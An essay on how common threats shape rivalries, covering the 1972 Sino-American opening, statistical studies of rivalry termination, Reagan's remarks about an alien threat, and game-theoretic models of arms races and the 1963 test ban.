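Nixon spent a week in China in February 1972. The joint statement that ended the visit, the Shanghai Communiqué, is unusual because each government set out its own views on the issues that divided them. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, these differences on major international questions came before the points of agreement. The two governments declared that neither should seek hegemony, meaning domination, in the Asia-Pacific region, and that both opposed any other country's efforts to establish it. PBS calls this a "not-so-thinly-veiled reference to the Soviet Union". But neither side promised to defend the other or to take any specific action if the Soviets attacked.

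On Taiwan, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait maintained that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. It neither challenged nor explicitly endorsed that position. It affirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement and its ultimate objective of withdrawing all its forces from the island, but set no date. China repeated that Taiwan was its internal affair. Neither government had to give up its claim, so they could work together while the dispute remained unresolved.

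They also began to share intelligence. In December 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan, Kissinger offered China's ambassador to the United Nations information about Soviet troop deployments. The Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972* lists a meeting during Nixon's visit at which Kissinger and Vice Foreign Minister Qiao Guanhua discussed "confidential information" along with the communiqué. Kissinger used that meeting to brief the Chinese, who had recently feared American collusion with Moscow, on Soviet forces near their border.

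In a passage of his memoirs printed in Time, Kissinger wrote that a common assessment of the international situation, rather than formal agreements, held the relationship together. The two countries aligned without forming an alliance. In 1973 they opened liaison offices, which did much of the work of embassies. They did not establish full diplomatic relations until January 1979, partly because the Watergate scandal weakened Nixon and partly because the United States was not ready to break with Taiwan. Until then the United States kept its embassy in Taipei and its treaty to defend the island.

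### Why the opening came when it did

By 1971 the Sino-Soviet split was more than a decade old, so hostility to Moscow can't by itself explain the timing. For much of the 1960s China also had reason to fear the United States. American planes began bombing North Vietnam regularly in 1965, and over the next four years China sent 320,000 engineering and anti-aircraft troops there. Around 1969 the Soviet Union replaced the United States as the greater danger to China. Nixon was starting to withdraw from Vietnam, while the Soviet Union was increasing its divisions near China from about 15 in the mid-1960s to more than 40 in the early 1970s. The Soviet Union had also nearly caught up with the United States in long-range nuclear missiles, which gave Washington more reason to want a counterweight.

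The worst of the war scare had passed by the time Kissinger arrived, 22 months after the marshals' September report, but the Soviet troops were still there. They were a standing threat of the kind Simmel had in mind, so the two governments had time to test each other's intentions, which they could hardly have done during an invasion.

Another explanation for the opening is that Nixon wanted help in leaving Vietnam. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reporting on documents released in 2002, said that his administration was determined to withdraw, even unilaterally and even if the South Vietnamese government fell. Kissinger tied most of the American forces on Taiwan to the war, which gave China a reason to want it over. Zhou promised to talk to Hanoi after the announcement of Nixon's visit, but he would not abandon his ally. North Vietnam launched a major offensive about a month after Nixon left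 China. In April, after Hanoi called off a private meeting, an American official handed Chinese diplomats in New York a note proposing a compromise, according to the Office of the Historian.

Vietnam therefore explains much of Nixon's interest and some of the terms he offered, but it explains less well why Mao invited him. The war's main effect on Beijing was to make the United States less frightening. The marshals had already concluded that defeat in Vietnam would discourage the Americans from attacking China, and an American withdrawal would move the nearest American army away from China's southern border. Ending the war thus also changed how China ranked its enemies, which makes the explanations hard to separate.

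American analysts suspected in June 1969 that Beijing was using the Soviet danger to restore unity at home, though they also thought its fear was genuine. Burr notes that a war-preparation directive in August also served to tighten control over workers and students. The Cultural Revolution had left China with almost no ambassadors abroad, so the country was poorly placed to explore a new relationship with the United States. Mao told Nixon that a reactionary group had opposed the opening and fled abroad by plane. He was alluding to Lin Biao, the defence minister, who died in a crash in Mongolia in September 1971. Historians still disagree about whether Lin opposed contact with the Americans.

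Domestic politics can explain why China took so long and why a few leaders handled the talks in secret. It does not explain very well why China chose the United States. An anti-Soviet campaign could have united the country without a visit from the leader of what Chinese propaganda called the imperialist camp. Kissinger attributed the halting progress in drafting the July announcement to a conflict between ideology and practical need, which suggests that Zhou was accepting political damage to get something he wanted from abroad.

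The political scientist Evelyn Goh's *Constructing the U.S. Rapprochement with China* (2005) traces the change to earlier shifts in American thinking. It argues that American officials debated reconciliation throughout the 1960s, as their image of China changed from a "red menace" to a troubled or resurgent country with which the United States could deal. Nixon's record supports this argument. In a 1967 article, more than a year before the Zhenbao clashes, he urged Americans to come to terms with the reality of China. Kissinger's memoir, as Time's *The China Connection* describes it, also presents the border clashes as an opportunity to pursue a policy Nixon already had in mind.

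Goh's account is most persuasive on why American policy differed between the early 1960s and 1969. In both periods the Soviet Union and China were quarrelling, partly over China's nuclear ambitions. Washington considered siding with Moscow against China in the first period but leaned towards China in the second. The Soviet Union had grown stronger in between, which may explain part of the reversal. But power does not determine whether a government sees a dangerous country as one to isolate or one to recruit, and by 1969 many American officials could imagine recruiting China.

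The Soviet threat explains China's decision better than it explains America's. Mao had few other reasons to see Nixon, whereas Nixon was also thinking of the war in Vietnam, had an older interest in China, and could use ties with Beijing in his dealings with Moscow.

### America on China's shoulders

The Soviet Union was a much greater threat to China than to the United States. Its army stood on China's border, and its nuclear forces could have destroyed China's few nuclear weapons or many of its cities. The United States had oceans on both sides and a nuclear arsenal that deterred Moscow from attacking. In the game introduced earlier, D was much larger for China. China therefore had reason to cooperate with a partner it barely trusted, and few ways to punish that partner for dealing with Moscow.

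Washington used this freedom openly. Moscow had been slow to agree to a summit with Nixon, but invited him within four weeks of the July 1971 announcement that he would visit Beijing. Washington gave the Chinese ambassador in Paris the text of its announcement of the Moscow summit before telling the press in October, according to the Office of the Historian. Nixon went to Moscow in May 1972, three months after his visit to China, and signed the first agreements to limit strategic nuclear weapons. The opening to China had helped him improve relations with the Soviet Union, the supposed common enemy.

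Mao complained to Kissinger on 21 October 1975 that the United States was using China to improve its relations with Moscow. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that meeting, Mao agreed that the two countries had common opponents, but counted America, the Soviet Union, Europe, Japan and China on his fingers to show that China came last. Tapping his shoulders, he said the Americans were "leaping to Moscow by way of our shoulders", which were now useless to them. Kissinger replied that using China in this way would be suicidal, and that the Soviet Union took up so much American attention only because it was a superpower.

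Mao also doubted that Americans would fight for Europe, and compared their likely conduct to the British evacuation from Dunkirk in 1940. According to an American paraphrase of his message, held by the USC U.S.-China Institute, he worried that détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow, would weaken Western defences and leave China under more pressure. He was less concerned that the superpowers would gang up on China. Mao feared that the United States, the better-protected partner, would relax while the Soviet army still threatened China.

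His complaint was fair, although Beijing had set out to use the Americans in much the same way. The marshals and Chen Yi had written frankly of exploiting the conflict between the superpowers. The Americans had more choices, however. In *Possible Approaches to Your China Trip*, written before President Gerald Ford's visit later in 1975, Kissinger (1975) admitted that relations had cooled but did not expect Beijing to end them. He wrote that a break would expose China further to Moscow and that the United States was its only real option. Because China was more exposed to the Soviet threat than the United States was, it found the alignment both frustrating and hard to leave.

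### After the Soviet threat faded

The two countries began to cooperate more closely in 1979, when they exchanged ambassadors and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. American listening posts in Xinjiang monitored Soviet missile tests, and in the 1980s Washington sold China some military equipment. But Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979 so that the United States could keep selling arms to Taiwan. A further communiqué in 1982 did not end the dispute over those sales.

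From 1982 China gradually repaired its relations with Moscow, and in May 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev visited Beijing. Less than three weeks after he left, Chinese troops killed large numbers of protesters around Tiananmen Square, and the United States suspended military sales to China. The end of the Soviet Union in 1991 removed the two countries' original reason for overlooking such disputes. The United States sold 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan in 1992. When China fired missiles into the waters near the island in 1995 and 1996, President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

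Sino-American relations did not collapse as those of the wartime allies had after 1945, partly because trade had given the two countries another reason to cooperate. Their trade in goods grew from about $5 billion in 1980 to more than $100 billion in 2000, and businesses in both had a stake in stable relations. By the late 2010s, however, each government was treating the other as its chief rival, and Taiwan was the dispute most likely to lead them to war.

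The strongest evidence that the Soviet threat mattered comes from an earlier Chinese offer. As Chen Yi recalled in his note, Beijing proposed talks between foreign ministers about Taiwan in 1955 and 1956, when it was still Moscow's ally, and Washington refused. The two countries' ambassadors then met 136 times in 16 years, by Zhou's count, without result. After 1969, the common enemy made both governments willing to hold high-level talks before settling Taiwan, though it did not persuade either to give up its position on the island.

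## Statistical research on outside threats and the end of rivalries

A few famous cases cannot show how often two rivals stay as hostile as before when they face an outside threat. Since the early 1990s, political scientists have tried to measure this by listing the rivalries of the past two centuries and comparing those that ended with those that continued. Rivals also fought most wars, 77 per cent of those from 1816 to 1999 and 91 per cent of those after 1945, according to a count cited in *Strategic Rivalries* (Echevarria 2026).

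### Listing rivalries and dating their ends

Most lists of rivalries start from the militarised interstate dispute, an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The political scientists Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz count two states as enduring rivals if they have had at least six such disputes over at least twenty years. Oh (2013) reports in *Understanding Contemporary Interstate Rivalries* that this rule gave 63 rivalries between 1816 and 1992, and that an update to 2001 raised the number to 115. William Thompson instead identifies rivals by whether leaders saw the other state as a competitor, a threat and an enemy. He and his colleagues find 173 of these "strategic rivalries" between 1816 and 2000.

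The two approaches can disagree about the same pair of states. The United States occupied Haiti more than once, so some lists count the two as rivals. Thompson's list leaves them out because Washington never regarded Haiti as a threat. *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End* (Cox 2010) describes a comparison of six datasets, the largest of which had 290 rivalries. Only 23 appeared in all six.

Deciding when a rivalry ended is even harder. Researchers commonly treat a rivalry as over after ten to fifteen years without a militarised dispute, a rule Oh calls highly arbitrary. If the two states clash again soon afterwards, researchers have to decide whether the old rivalry has resumed or a new one has begun. D. Scott Bennett, whose studies are the main statistical work on outside threats, also requires the two states to have settled their main disputes. By that standard, the Sino-American rivalry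 did not end in 1972, because Taiwan was still in dispute.

Researchers cannot observe fear directly, so they code outside threats from visible signs, such as the number of a state's other rivals, recent military threats against it, or a third state hostile to both members of a pair. These measures are not interchangeable, because a state with three rivals may fear only one of them, and two rivals may each have a dangerous enemy without sharing one.

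### The yearly chance that a rivalry ends

The standard tool is the hazard model, which estimates the chance that an ongoing rivalry will end in the coming year. Suppose that chance is normally 2 per cent and an outside threat doubles it to 4 per cent. The chance that the rivalry ends within ten years then rises from about 18 per cent to about 34 per cent. That would be a large effect, but about two out of three rivalries would still continue after ten years under the threat.

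*Beyond a Dyadic Approach* (Lee 2020) examines 371 rivalries between 1900 and 2001, 75 of which had not ended. Comparing average lengths would be simpler than using a hazard model, but the full lengths of these 75 are unknown. A hazard model can still include them, because each adds years in which the rivalry could have ended and did not.

Bennett's 1998 study used a version called the Weibull model, which lets the hazard change as a rivalry ages. It can be written as

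h(t) = λ × p × t^(p − 1) × e^(βx)

Here h(t) is the hazard when the rivalry is t years old, and λ sets its general level. The variable x is 1 when there is an outside threat and 0 otherwise, and β measures the threat's effect. The hazard ratio, e^β, is the factor by which the threat multiplies the hazard, so a ratio of 2 means that the threat doubles the chance of an ending. The rivalry's age makes no difference if p is 1, but old rivalries are more likely to end than young ones if p is greater than 1. With p at 1.5, for example, the hazard doubles between year 10 and year 40 even if nothing else changes. A researcher who ignored this might attribute an ending to a threat that arrived in year 40, when the ending was becoming more likely anyway.

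### Bennett's tests

Bennett's *Security, bargaining, and the end of interstate rivalry* (1996) starts from the idea that a rivalry ends when leaders on both sides are simultaneously willing to accept some settlement. An outside military threat should make a leader accept terms he would otherwise reject. The argument does not strictly require the two rivals to fear the same state, since leaders with separate enemies would both have reason to end a burdensome rivalry.

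The study covered rivalries from 1816 to 1988 and found that they were more likely to end when the rivals faced outside military threats. They were also more likely to end when issue salience was low, meaning that the issues in dispute mattered less to the two states. The balance of power between the rivals, fighting a war, and the division of the world between two superpowers made no difference to how long a rivalry lasted. This is the most direct statistical support for the claim that threats reconcile rivals, though it concerns the end of rivalries rather than limited cooperation. The finding on salience suggests that a threat is less likely to reconcile rivals quarrelling over something like Taiwan than rivals quarrelling over fishing grounds.

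A year later, Bennett (1997) showed in *Measuring Rivalry Termination, 1816-1992* how much such results depend on the dates used. He argued that counting years without disputes misses the true end of most rivalries because it does not identify when the states resolved the issues between them. He searched public documents and statements for evidence of a settlement, and used that evidence together with the absence of disputes to redate the rivalries on a list by Goertz and Diehl. Some of the dates changed significantly, and a model of rivalry termination produced different results when he tested it on the new dates.

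Whether a case supports the argument that shared threats end rivalries can depend on how the researcher dates the end of the rivalry. In a hypothetical case, two rivals clash for the last time in 1950, a common enemy appears in 1955, and the rivals sign a settlement in 1960. If the researcher dates the end from the last clash, the rivalry ended before the threat appeared, and the case counts against the argument. If the researcher dates it from the settlement, the case counts in favour.

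Bennett's *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998) then combined the competing explanations in one model and tested them on 63 enduring rivalries. Domestic politics and issue salience were the most likely causes of termination. The findings on security and on political shocks, meaning sudden upheavals such as a world war, depended on how Bennett measured these factors. Rivalries became more likely to end the longer they lasted, and some of the causal relationships seemed to differ before and after the Second World War. Cox, who read the full results, adds that a change of political system was among the strongest influences, and that studying a different period could lead to contradictory conclusions.

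The 1998 results weaken the case that outside threats end rivalries, but they do not refute it. A threat may work through domestic politics. If a government falls because it failed to deal with a dangerous neighbour, and its successor makes peace with an old rival, a model that includes both causes may attribute the peace to the change of government and make the threat look unimportant. Still, a strong and direct effect should persist under a reasonable change in how researchers measure it, and this one did not do so reliably.

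### Common enemies and common friends

Most of this work treats each pair of rivals separately. Lee's research looks at triangles of states, so it comes closest to testing the proverb. It draws on the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory of 1946, in which a triangle is stable if all three relationships are friendly, or if two are hostile and one is friendly. Three mutual enemies are unstable, so one of the hostile relationships should become friendly, but the theory does not predict which one. In the triangle of China, the Soviet Union and the United States, the theory would have been equally consistent with Moscow and Washington joining forces against Beijing, as some American officials had once considered.

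Lee's results have changed between versions. In the 2020 analysis, a rivalry whose members shared a friend had a hazard ratio of 5.177, which would raise a 2 per cent yearly chance of ending to about 10 per cent. In a second model, the ratio for a triangle of three rivals was 0.259, which would cut the 2 per cent chance to about 0.5 per cent, the reverse of what the proverb predicts. The abstract of an early draft of Lee's *Triangles, Major Powers, and Rivalry Duration* likewise gives the main role to common friends, especially when the friend is a major power.

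The published article gives more support to the idea that common enemies help end rivalries. In *Triangles, Major Powers, and Rivalry Duration*, Lee (2023) expects rivals with a common enemy to settle because each must decide which threat to deal with first, and rivals with a common ally to settle because the ally can pass information between them. A third state that is one rival's friend and the other's enemy should, in Lee's account, prolong the rivalry by creating stable blocs. Lee finds that common enemies mainly affect rivalries between a major and a minor power, while common allies and third states that take sides matter more when both rivals are minor powers.

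In the most direct modern test, common enemies have an effect, but only for some pairs of rivals, and an earlier version of the same project suggested the opposite. The main results also concern minor powers or unequal pairs, so they offer little guidance about pairs of major powers, which have few historical examples.

Other work on connected rivalries also casts doubt on the proverb. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Tennessee, Spence finds that rivalries with more links to other rivalries tend to last longer, and that cutting those links significantly shortens the rivalries. An outside enemy can evidently give two rivals more to quarrel about, for instance when one of them arms against it and alarms the other.

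### Whom threatened states accommodate

Rivals can also become friendlier without ending their rivalry. Researchers call this accommodation, and they have better evidence that outside threats cause it. Akcinaroglu, Radziszewski and Diehl (2014), in *The Effects of Rivalry on Rivalry*, studied enduring rivalries from 1966 to 1999 to see what a state with several rivals does when one of them threatens it. They argue that conciliating one rival frees resources for dealing with another.

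When the threats were severe but few, states preferred to accommodate a rival that had not made them, and gave such rivals larger concessions. But the stronger the threatening rival was compared with its target, the more likely the target was to accommodate it. An overwhelmingly strong enemy may therefore win concessions for itself instead of pushing its target towards other rivals. Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler resembles this pattern, although Stalin also gained territory from it.

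Only one of the two rivals needs to be under threat for this to happen. The threatened state wants a quiet border, and the other may just welcome the concessions. This is a weaker result than joint action against a common danger, though a researcher who saw only that relations had improved might confuse the two.

Which rival a threatened state approaches also depends on that rival's other ties. Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski (2017), in *Web of Links*, used post-Cold War data and found support for the idea that threatened states accommodate rivals with economic ties to other countries, since those ties provide leverage or information that can calm a crisis. Threatened states are less inclined to approach a rival that has military alliances with their other rivals, because it already has credible allies and less reason to respond.

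Accommodation between rivals usually does not last. Radziszewski and Berkowitz, in *Managing Conflict Between International Rivals*, define it as a year in which friendly gestures between enemies outnumber hostile ones. In their data for 1966–1999, accommodation after a militarised dispute between two rivals lasted for one year in half the cases and for five years in a fifth. Most failures therefore came early. After the first year, roughly a fifth of the remaining cases failed each year on average.

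Accommodation was more likely to last when one side was much stronger than the other, and states with several outside rivals were generally more willing to keep working with an enemy. Radziszewski and Berkowitz suggest that the United States, faced with both Russia and China, might therefore look for areas of cooperation. Their example of long accommodation is the restraint that Finland and Sweden showed towards Moscow for decades. Neither could match Russian power, and the relationship did not depend on a common enemy. Both gave up the policy when American assurances made NATO membership look attainable.

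Economic and political crises at home had the opposite effect. Talks about Spanish Sahara went well in 1974, but cooperation stopped the next year when King Hassan II of Morocco, whose domestic support was falling, sent hundreds of thousands of Moroccans marching into the territory.

### What else ends rivalries

As explanations for why rivalries end, changes inside states have at least as much statistical support as outside threats. *Democracy, regime change, and rivalry termination* (Bennett 1996) found strong evidence that rivalries end when one of the states changes its political system, and weaker evidence that they end when both states are democracies. The process of democratisation seemed to have little effect. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) found that a change in the groups that keep a leader in power can end a rivalry even without a change of regime. Some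 of those groups pay for the rivalry and others profit from it, so a leader with new supporters may have new reasons to settle.

Prins and Daxecker (2007), in *Committed To Peace*, disagree with Bennett about democratisation. They used Thompson's list of rivalries and found that movement towards democracy shortened them, as did democracy combined with economic development. Joint membership of international organisations with procedures for settling disputes also shortened rivalries. Diehl and Goertz's list gave similar results, so the choice of list probably does not explain the disagreement with Bennett.

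One argument, drawn from Fearon, concerns the fear of being exploited. Elections, open markets and international organisations give a government more to lose if it breaks its word. An outside threat can make an agreement more valuable, but it doesn't make a rival's promise more believable once the threat has gone. This may partly explain why wartime partners return to their quarrels so quickly.

Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly (2013) argue in *How Rivalries End* that leaders have settled expectations of a rival and rarely revise them without a shock. Someone in power must also draw a new conclusion from the shock, and the rival must reciprocate friendly moves, or the old expectations return. In their account, a new outside enemy is one of several possible shocks, along with economic crisis, defeat and revolution.

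Cox's theory is similar but puts more weight on failure. In his account, a state revises its policy only after failures both abroad and at home have strengthened the doves in government against the hawks. To test this, he compared rivalries that a state ended with others that the same state did not. In the 1920s Peru had disputes with Chile, Colombia and Ecuador. It reached agreements with Chile and Colombia, but the dispute with Ecuador continued into the 1990s. Having several rivals at once may have given Peru a reason to settle with some of them, but it cannot explain which. Cox argues that Peru did not settle with Ecuador because it had already obtained much of the land it wanted from Ecuador by dealing with Colombia, and because Ecuador was too unstable to keep up a long negotiation.

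Oh finds no general connection between the end of the Cold War and the end of rivalries that began after the Second World War, even though the end of the Cold War was as large a shock as any since 1945. North and South Korea remained enemies. Argentina and Chile settled in 1985, before the Cold War ended, and both were part of a wave of democratisation around that time.

### Problems of cause and measurement

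A rivalry can also end because one of the rivals drops out. Echevarria reports figures from Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly on 139 endings. Of these, 76 came through peaceful de-escalation and 62 came because one side lost its capacity to compete, usually through military defeat or collapse (the published figures leave one case unaccounted for). Lithuania and Poland, for example, quarrelled over Vilnius between the world wars until Germany and the Soviet Union destroyed Poland in 1939. A careless researcher could count this as a rivalry that ended under an outside threat, although the threat did not reconcile the two states.

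The studies also have few endings to work with. If 20 endings occurred in 500 years of rivalry under an outside threat and 40 in 2,000 years without one, the yearly rates would be 4 and 2 per cent. The threat would seem to double the chance of peace, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.4. If better dating moved six of the endings from threatened to unthreatened years, the rates would be 2.8 and 2.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference. Bennett's redating could have had effects of this kind. Adding more explanations to the model also leaves fewer endings with which to estimate the effect of each.

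Standard models also assume that every rivalry will eventually end. Williford (2021), in *Using the Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, shows how this assumption can mislead when some cases will never experience the event. The cure model separately estimates whether a case can end and, if so, how soon. Applied to rivalries, it might show that outside threats hasten settlements that were already possible but do nothing for rivals whose claims cannot be reconciled, a difference that standard models would average out.

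The hardest problem is that peace between rivals can cause conflict with an outsider. In April 1941 Japan and the Soviet Union, which had fought a large battle on the Mongolian border two years earlier, signed a neutrality pact. In December Japan attacked the United States and Britain. The pact had made it safer for Japan to expand southward, but yearly data would show the friendlier rivalry and the new outside enemy in the same year, and a researcher might conclude that the enemy had brought the rivals together. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the threat a year or more before the outcome, though governments often act on dangers they see coming. A second problem is that a leader who already wants to settle with a rival has reason to exaggerate an outside danger to win over opponents at home.

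Almost all the threats in these studies are hostile states. Bennett looked for military threats and Lee for third parties in a network of countries, while the accommodation studies began with threats from rivals. A few researchers have examined natural disasters separately, but the main datasets don't record non-military dangers. The proposed mechanism is that a state settles a border dispute so it can move soldiers and money to another frontier. Troops freed this way can't be sent against a virus, so the results can't be applied to non-military dangers without further argument.

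## Threats from outside and threats the rivals create themselves

On 19 November 1985, during his first summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva, Ronald Reagan answered a toast at dinner. According to the State Department's *Impromptu Toasts by the Two Principals* (1985), he said he had just told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that news of hostile aliens approaching on Halley's Comet would unite all the peoples of the world. Reagan often repeated this idea, probably the best-known statement of the hope that a common threat unites rivals. But nobody on Earth would be to blame for an alien invasion, while the two leaders had come to Geneva to discuss weapons their own governments had built.

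### What Reagan and Gorbachev said about aliens

Two weeks after the summit, Reagan told students at Fallston High School in Maryland that he had also put the idea to Gorbachev in private. In the speech, published by the Reagan Library (1985), he said that a threat from another planet would make the two countries forget "all the little local differences" between them. Stars and Stripes, the newspaper of the American forces in Europe, reported the story on 6 December in *Alien threat would unite world Reagan says* (1985).

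Later accounts embellished it. Smithsonian magazine's *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War* claims that the two men talked on a walk with only their interpreters, and that the public did not learn the details until Gorbachev gave an interview in 2009. But Reagan had described the conversation to an audience at a school within two weeks. In the 2009 interview, which NewsBusters' *Gorbachev on PBS* (2009) quotes, Gorbachev recalled Reagan suddenly asking whether the Soviet Union would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. He said he replied, "No doubt about it," and Reagan said the Americans would do the same. The evidence for this exchange of promises is Gorbachev's recollection, more than 23 years later.

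The State Department's notes of the leaders' private talk that afternoon, *Reagan-Gorbachev Afternoon Tete-a-Tete* (1985), don't mention aliens. On the walk to the pool house where they met, the two men talked about Reagan's old films. But the notes are a summary, and the leaders had other private conversations in Geneva, so Reagan may well have asked his question. The dinner toast is the firmest evidence that he raised the idea there.

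Reagan's idea that an alien threat would unite rival states embarrassed some of his advisers. The History News Network traces the idea to the 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* and reports that Colin Powell, later his national security adviser, rolled his eyes at what he called "little green men". In the film, a visitor from space warns that other planets will destroy the Earth if humans take their violence beyond it, so the danger in Reagan's source was one that people would bring on themselves.

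Gorbachev replied publicly at a Moscow peace forum in February 1987. He said he would not dispute the president's hypothesis, although it might be premature to worry about such an invasion (Gorbachev, 1987, *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee*). He thought it was more important to deal with the troubles that had already entered "our common home", above all the nuclear threat.

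Reagan ended up close to the same position. In his United Nations speech that September (Reagan Library, 1987), he imagined an alien threat, then asked whether an alien force was not already among us, meaning war and the threat of war. He gave a Chicago audience another version the following year. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Nuclear Arms Analogy Loses Chicagoans in the Heavens* described the remarks as being about what it might take to eliminate nuclear weapons.

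Neither Reagan nor Gorbachev treated the rivalry as over, and each could describe nuclear war as a danger to everyone while blaming the other for much of that danger. In the same United Nations speech, Reagan told the Soviet Union to leave Afghanistan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Perils ABM Pact* (1987) reported that Gorbachev, in the Moscow speech, accused the United States of planning to "bust" the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

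### Pooling strength and giving it up

A threat is exogenous if it is independent of the rivals' competition and endogenous if that competition feeds it, so the classification depends on which two states are the rivals. China's ambush on the Ussuri River in 1969 made a Soviet attack on China more likely, so that danger was endogenous to the Sino-Soviet rivalry. The danger owed much less to China's rivalry with the United States, which is one reason China and the United States could join forces against it.

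Each rival benefits from the other's strength when the threat is exogenous. American trucks helped the Red Army defeat Germany, and a rocket that could deflect an asteroid would be welcome no matter who built it. With an endogenous threat, the rival's strength is a large part of the danger. Two states that fear a nuclear war with each other gain little by pooling their missiles. Each has to build fewer or limit how it uses them, and believe that the other is doing the same.

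Verification matters much more when a government relies on its rival's restraint than when it receives aid. It can count aid at the docks, but to confirm restraint it needs evidence that something is not happening, perhaps in a laboratory or a closed city. A state that discovers a secret weapons programme late may also never catch up, whereas an ally that fails to send its trucks can send them next month.

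The pool-house talk shows how hard this was. Reagan wanted to keep his Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles. He compared it to the gas masks that countries kept after agreeing in 1925 not to use poison gas, and he offered to share the results. Gorbachev replied that such a shield would work only against a weakened retaliatory strike, which would make it most useful to whichever side attacked first, and that the Soviet Union would respond by adding offensive missiles. Scholars call this a security dilemma, because what one state does to protect itself makes the other less safe.

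Gorbachev also asked why he should believe the promise to share when Washington did not believe Moscow's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Reagan answered that they could sign an agreement. Gorbachev offered to open Soviet laboratories to American experts, but only to verify a ban on space weapons, and Reagan did not want a ban. By 1987 Gorbachev was calling for the strictest possible verification and asking to inspect American bases in other countries. He told the Moscow forum that it was wrong to demand trust before disarmament, since states build trust by solving problems together. He may be right, but a government still has to decide how much to risk on the first joint project.

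Threats from outside do not guarantee cooperation either, since a state may leave the work to its rival. Suppose two states would each lose 10 to such a threat, and each can spend 6 to reduce the loss by 4 for both of them. If neither spends, each loses 10, and if both spend, each loses 8. But if only one spends, it loses 12 and its rival loses only 6. Each state therefore prefers not to spend, whatever the other does, and both lose 10. This free riding has the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, a state that spends alone can stop and be no worse off than if it had never started, whereas a state that has held back in an arms race may already have lost its position.

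### When a race is worth the risk

Now suppose two rivals are each deciding whether to race for a dangerous weapon. Each state that races adds 5 to the damage both can expect from an accident or unintended war. A state that races alone also gains an edge worth 6 at its rival's expense. If both race, neither gets the edge. The second column of results is for damage of 10 per racer.

| What happens | Value to a state, damage of 5 per racer | Value with damage of 10 per racer |
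|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| This state races alone | −5 + 6 = 1 | −10 + 6 = −4 |
| Only the rival races | −5 − 6 = −11 | −10 − 6 = −16 |
| Both race | −10 | −20 |

With damage of 5, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (1 against 0) or races (−10 against −11). Both therefore race and end up at −10, although both could have had 0. This Prisoner's Dilemma arises because each state's racing harms both states. Each government weighs the edge of 6 against the damage of 5 that its own racing will do to it, and ignores the 5 that it inflicts on its rival.

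When the damage per racer rises to 10, the edge from racing no longer outweighs it. Each state then does better by holding back, whether its rival holds back (0 rather than −4) or races (−16 rather than −20). Neither needs to trust the other, and both end at 0. The greater danger leaves both better off, as long as both believe in it. A government that wrongly puts the damage at 5 will keep racing, and its more cautious rival will end at −16. Models of a race to build powerful AI use similar comparisons.

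A state has reason to stop racing only if the damage it does to itself by racing is larger than the advantage it hopes to win. Two rivals can therefore both keep racing even when the danger is grave enough to ruin them both.

Inspection can help when the danger alone is too weak to stop rivals from racing. In the case with damage of 5, suppose the rivals have agreed not to race. If inspectors catch a cheat early, the other state starts racing too and both end at −10. A cheat they miss gets 1. If q is the chance of being caught, cheating yields 1 − 11q on average, so a state expects to lose by cheating once q is above one in eleven. With an edge of 20, however, a cheat they miss would get 15, and the inspectors would have to catch more than three in five. The more a state can gain by racing alone, the more each state has to let the other see, often in the places it most wants to hide.

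The example assumes that two racers do exactly twice the damage of one, but two governments that both refuse to back down in a nuclear crisis may do far more. If the damage is 5 with one racer but 20 with two, a state prefers to press on when its rival gives way (a payoff of 1 rather than 0) and to give way when its rival presses on (−11 rather than −20). This is the game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Both drivers want to avoid a crash, but each wants the other to swerve.

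*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, is about this mixture of shared and opposed interests. Schelling argued that states in conflict are usually bargaining, because each can gain or lose by what the other does and both want to avoid mutual ruin. He also argued that a state can use the shared danger against its rival by letting a crisis become a little less controllable. This raises the risk for both sides and leaves the rival to decide whether to go on. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. The tactic cannot work on an asteroid, which makes no decisions, but it can work on a frightened rival, so a leader may increase an endogenous threat on purpose.

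### The missile crisis and the agreements of 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy sent the navy to stop further shipments and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. The same day, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. The next day Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

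Kennedy and Khrushchev had both deliberately used the risk of war to get their way, then found they could not fully control it. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the chance of war between one in three and even. Slow communications had made things worse. A long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full, and he announced his final decision over Moscow radio to save time.

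In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The hotline came into service at the end of August. It was a pair of teleprinter links, on the theory that written messages are harder to misunderstand. Schelling had been among those urging such a link, which fit his view that enemies can cooperate to make war less likely without becoming friends.

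The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed on 5 August. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not verify a ban on them without inspections inside each other's territory. Each side could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but seismologists of the time could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. Washington wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies and offered two or three.

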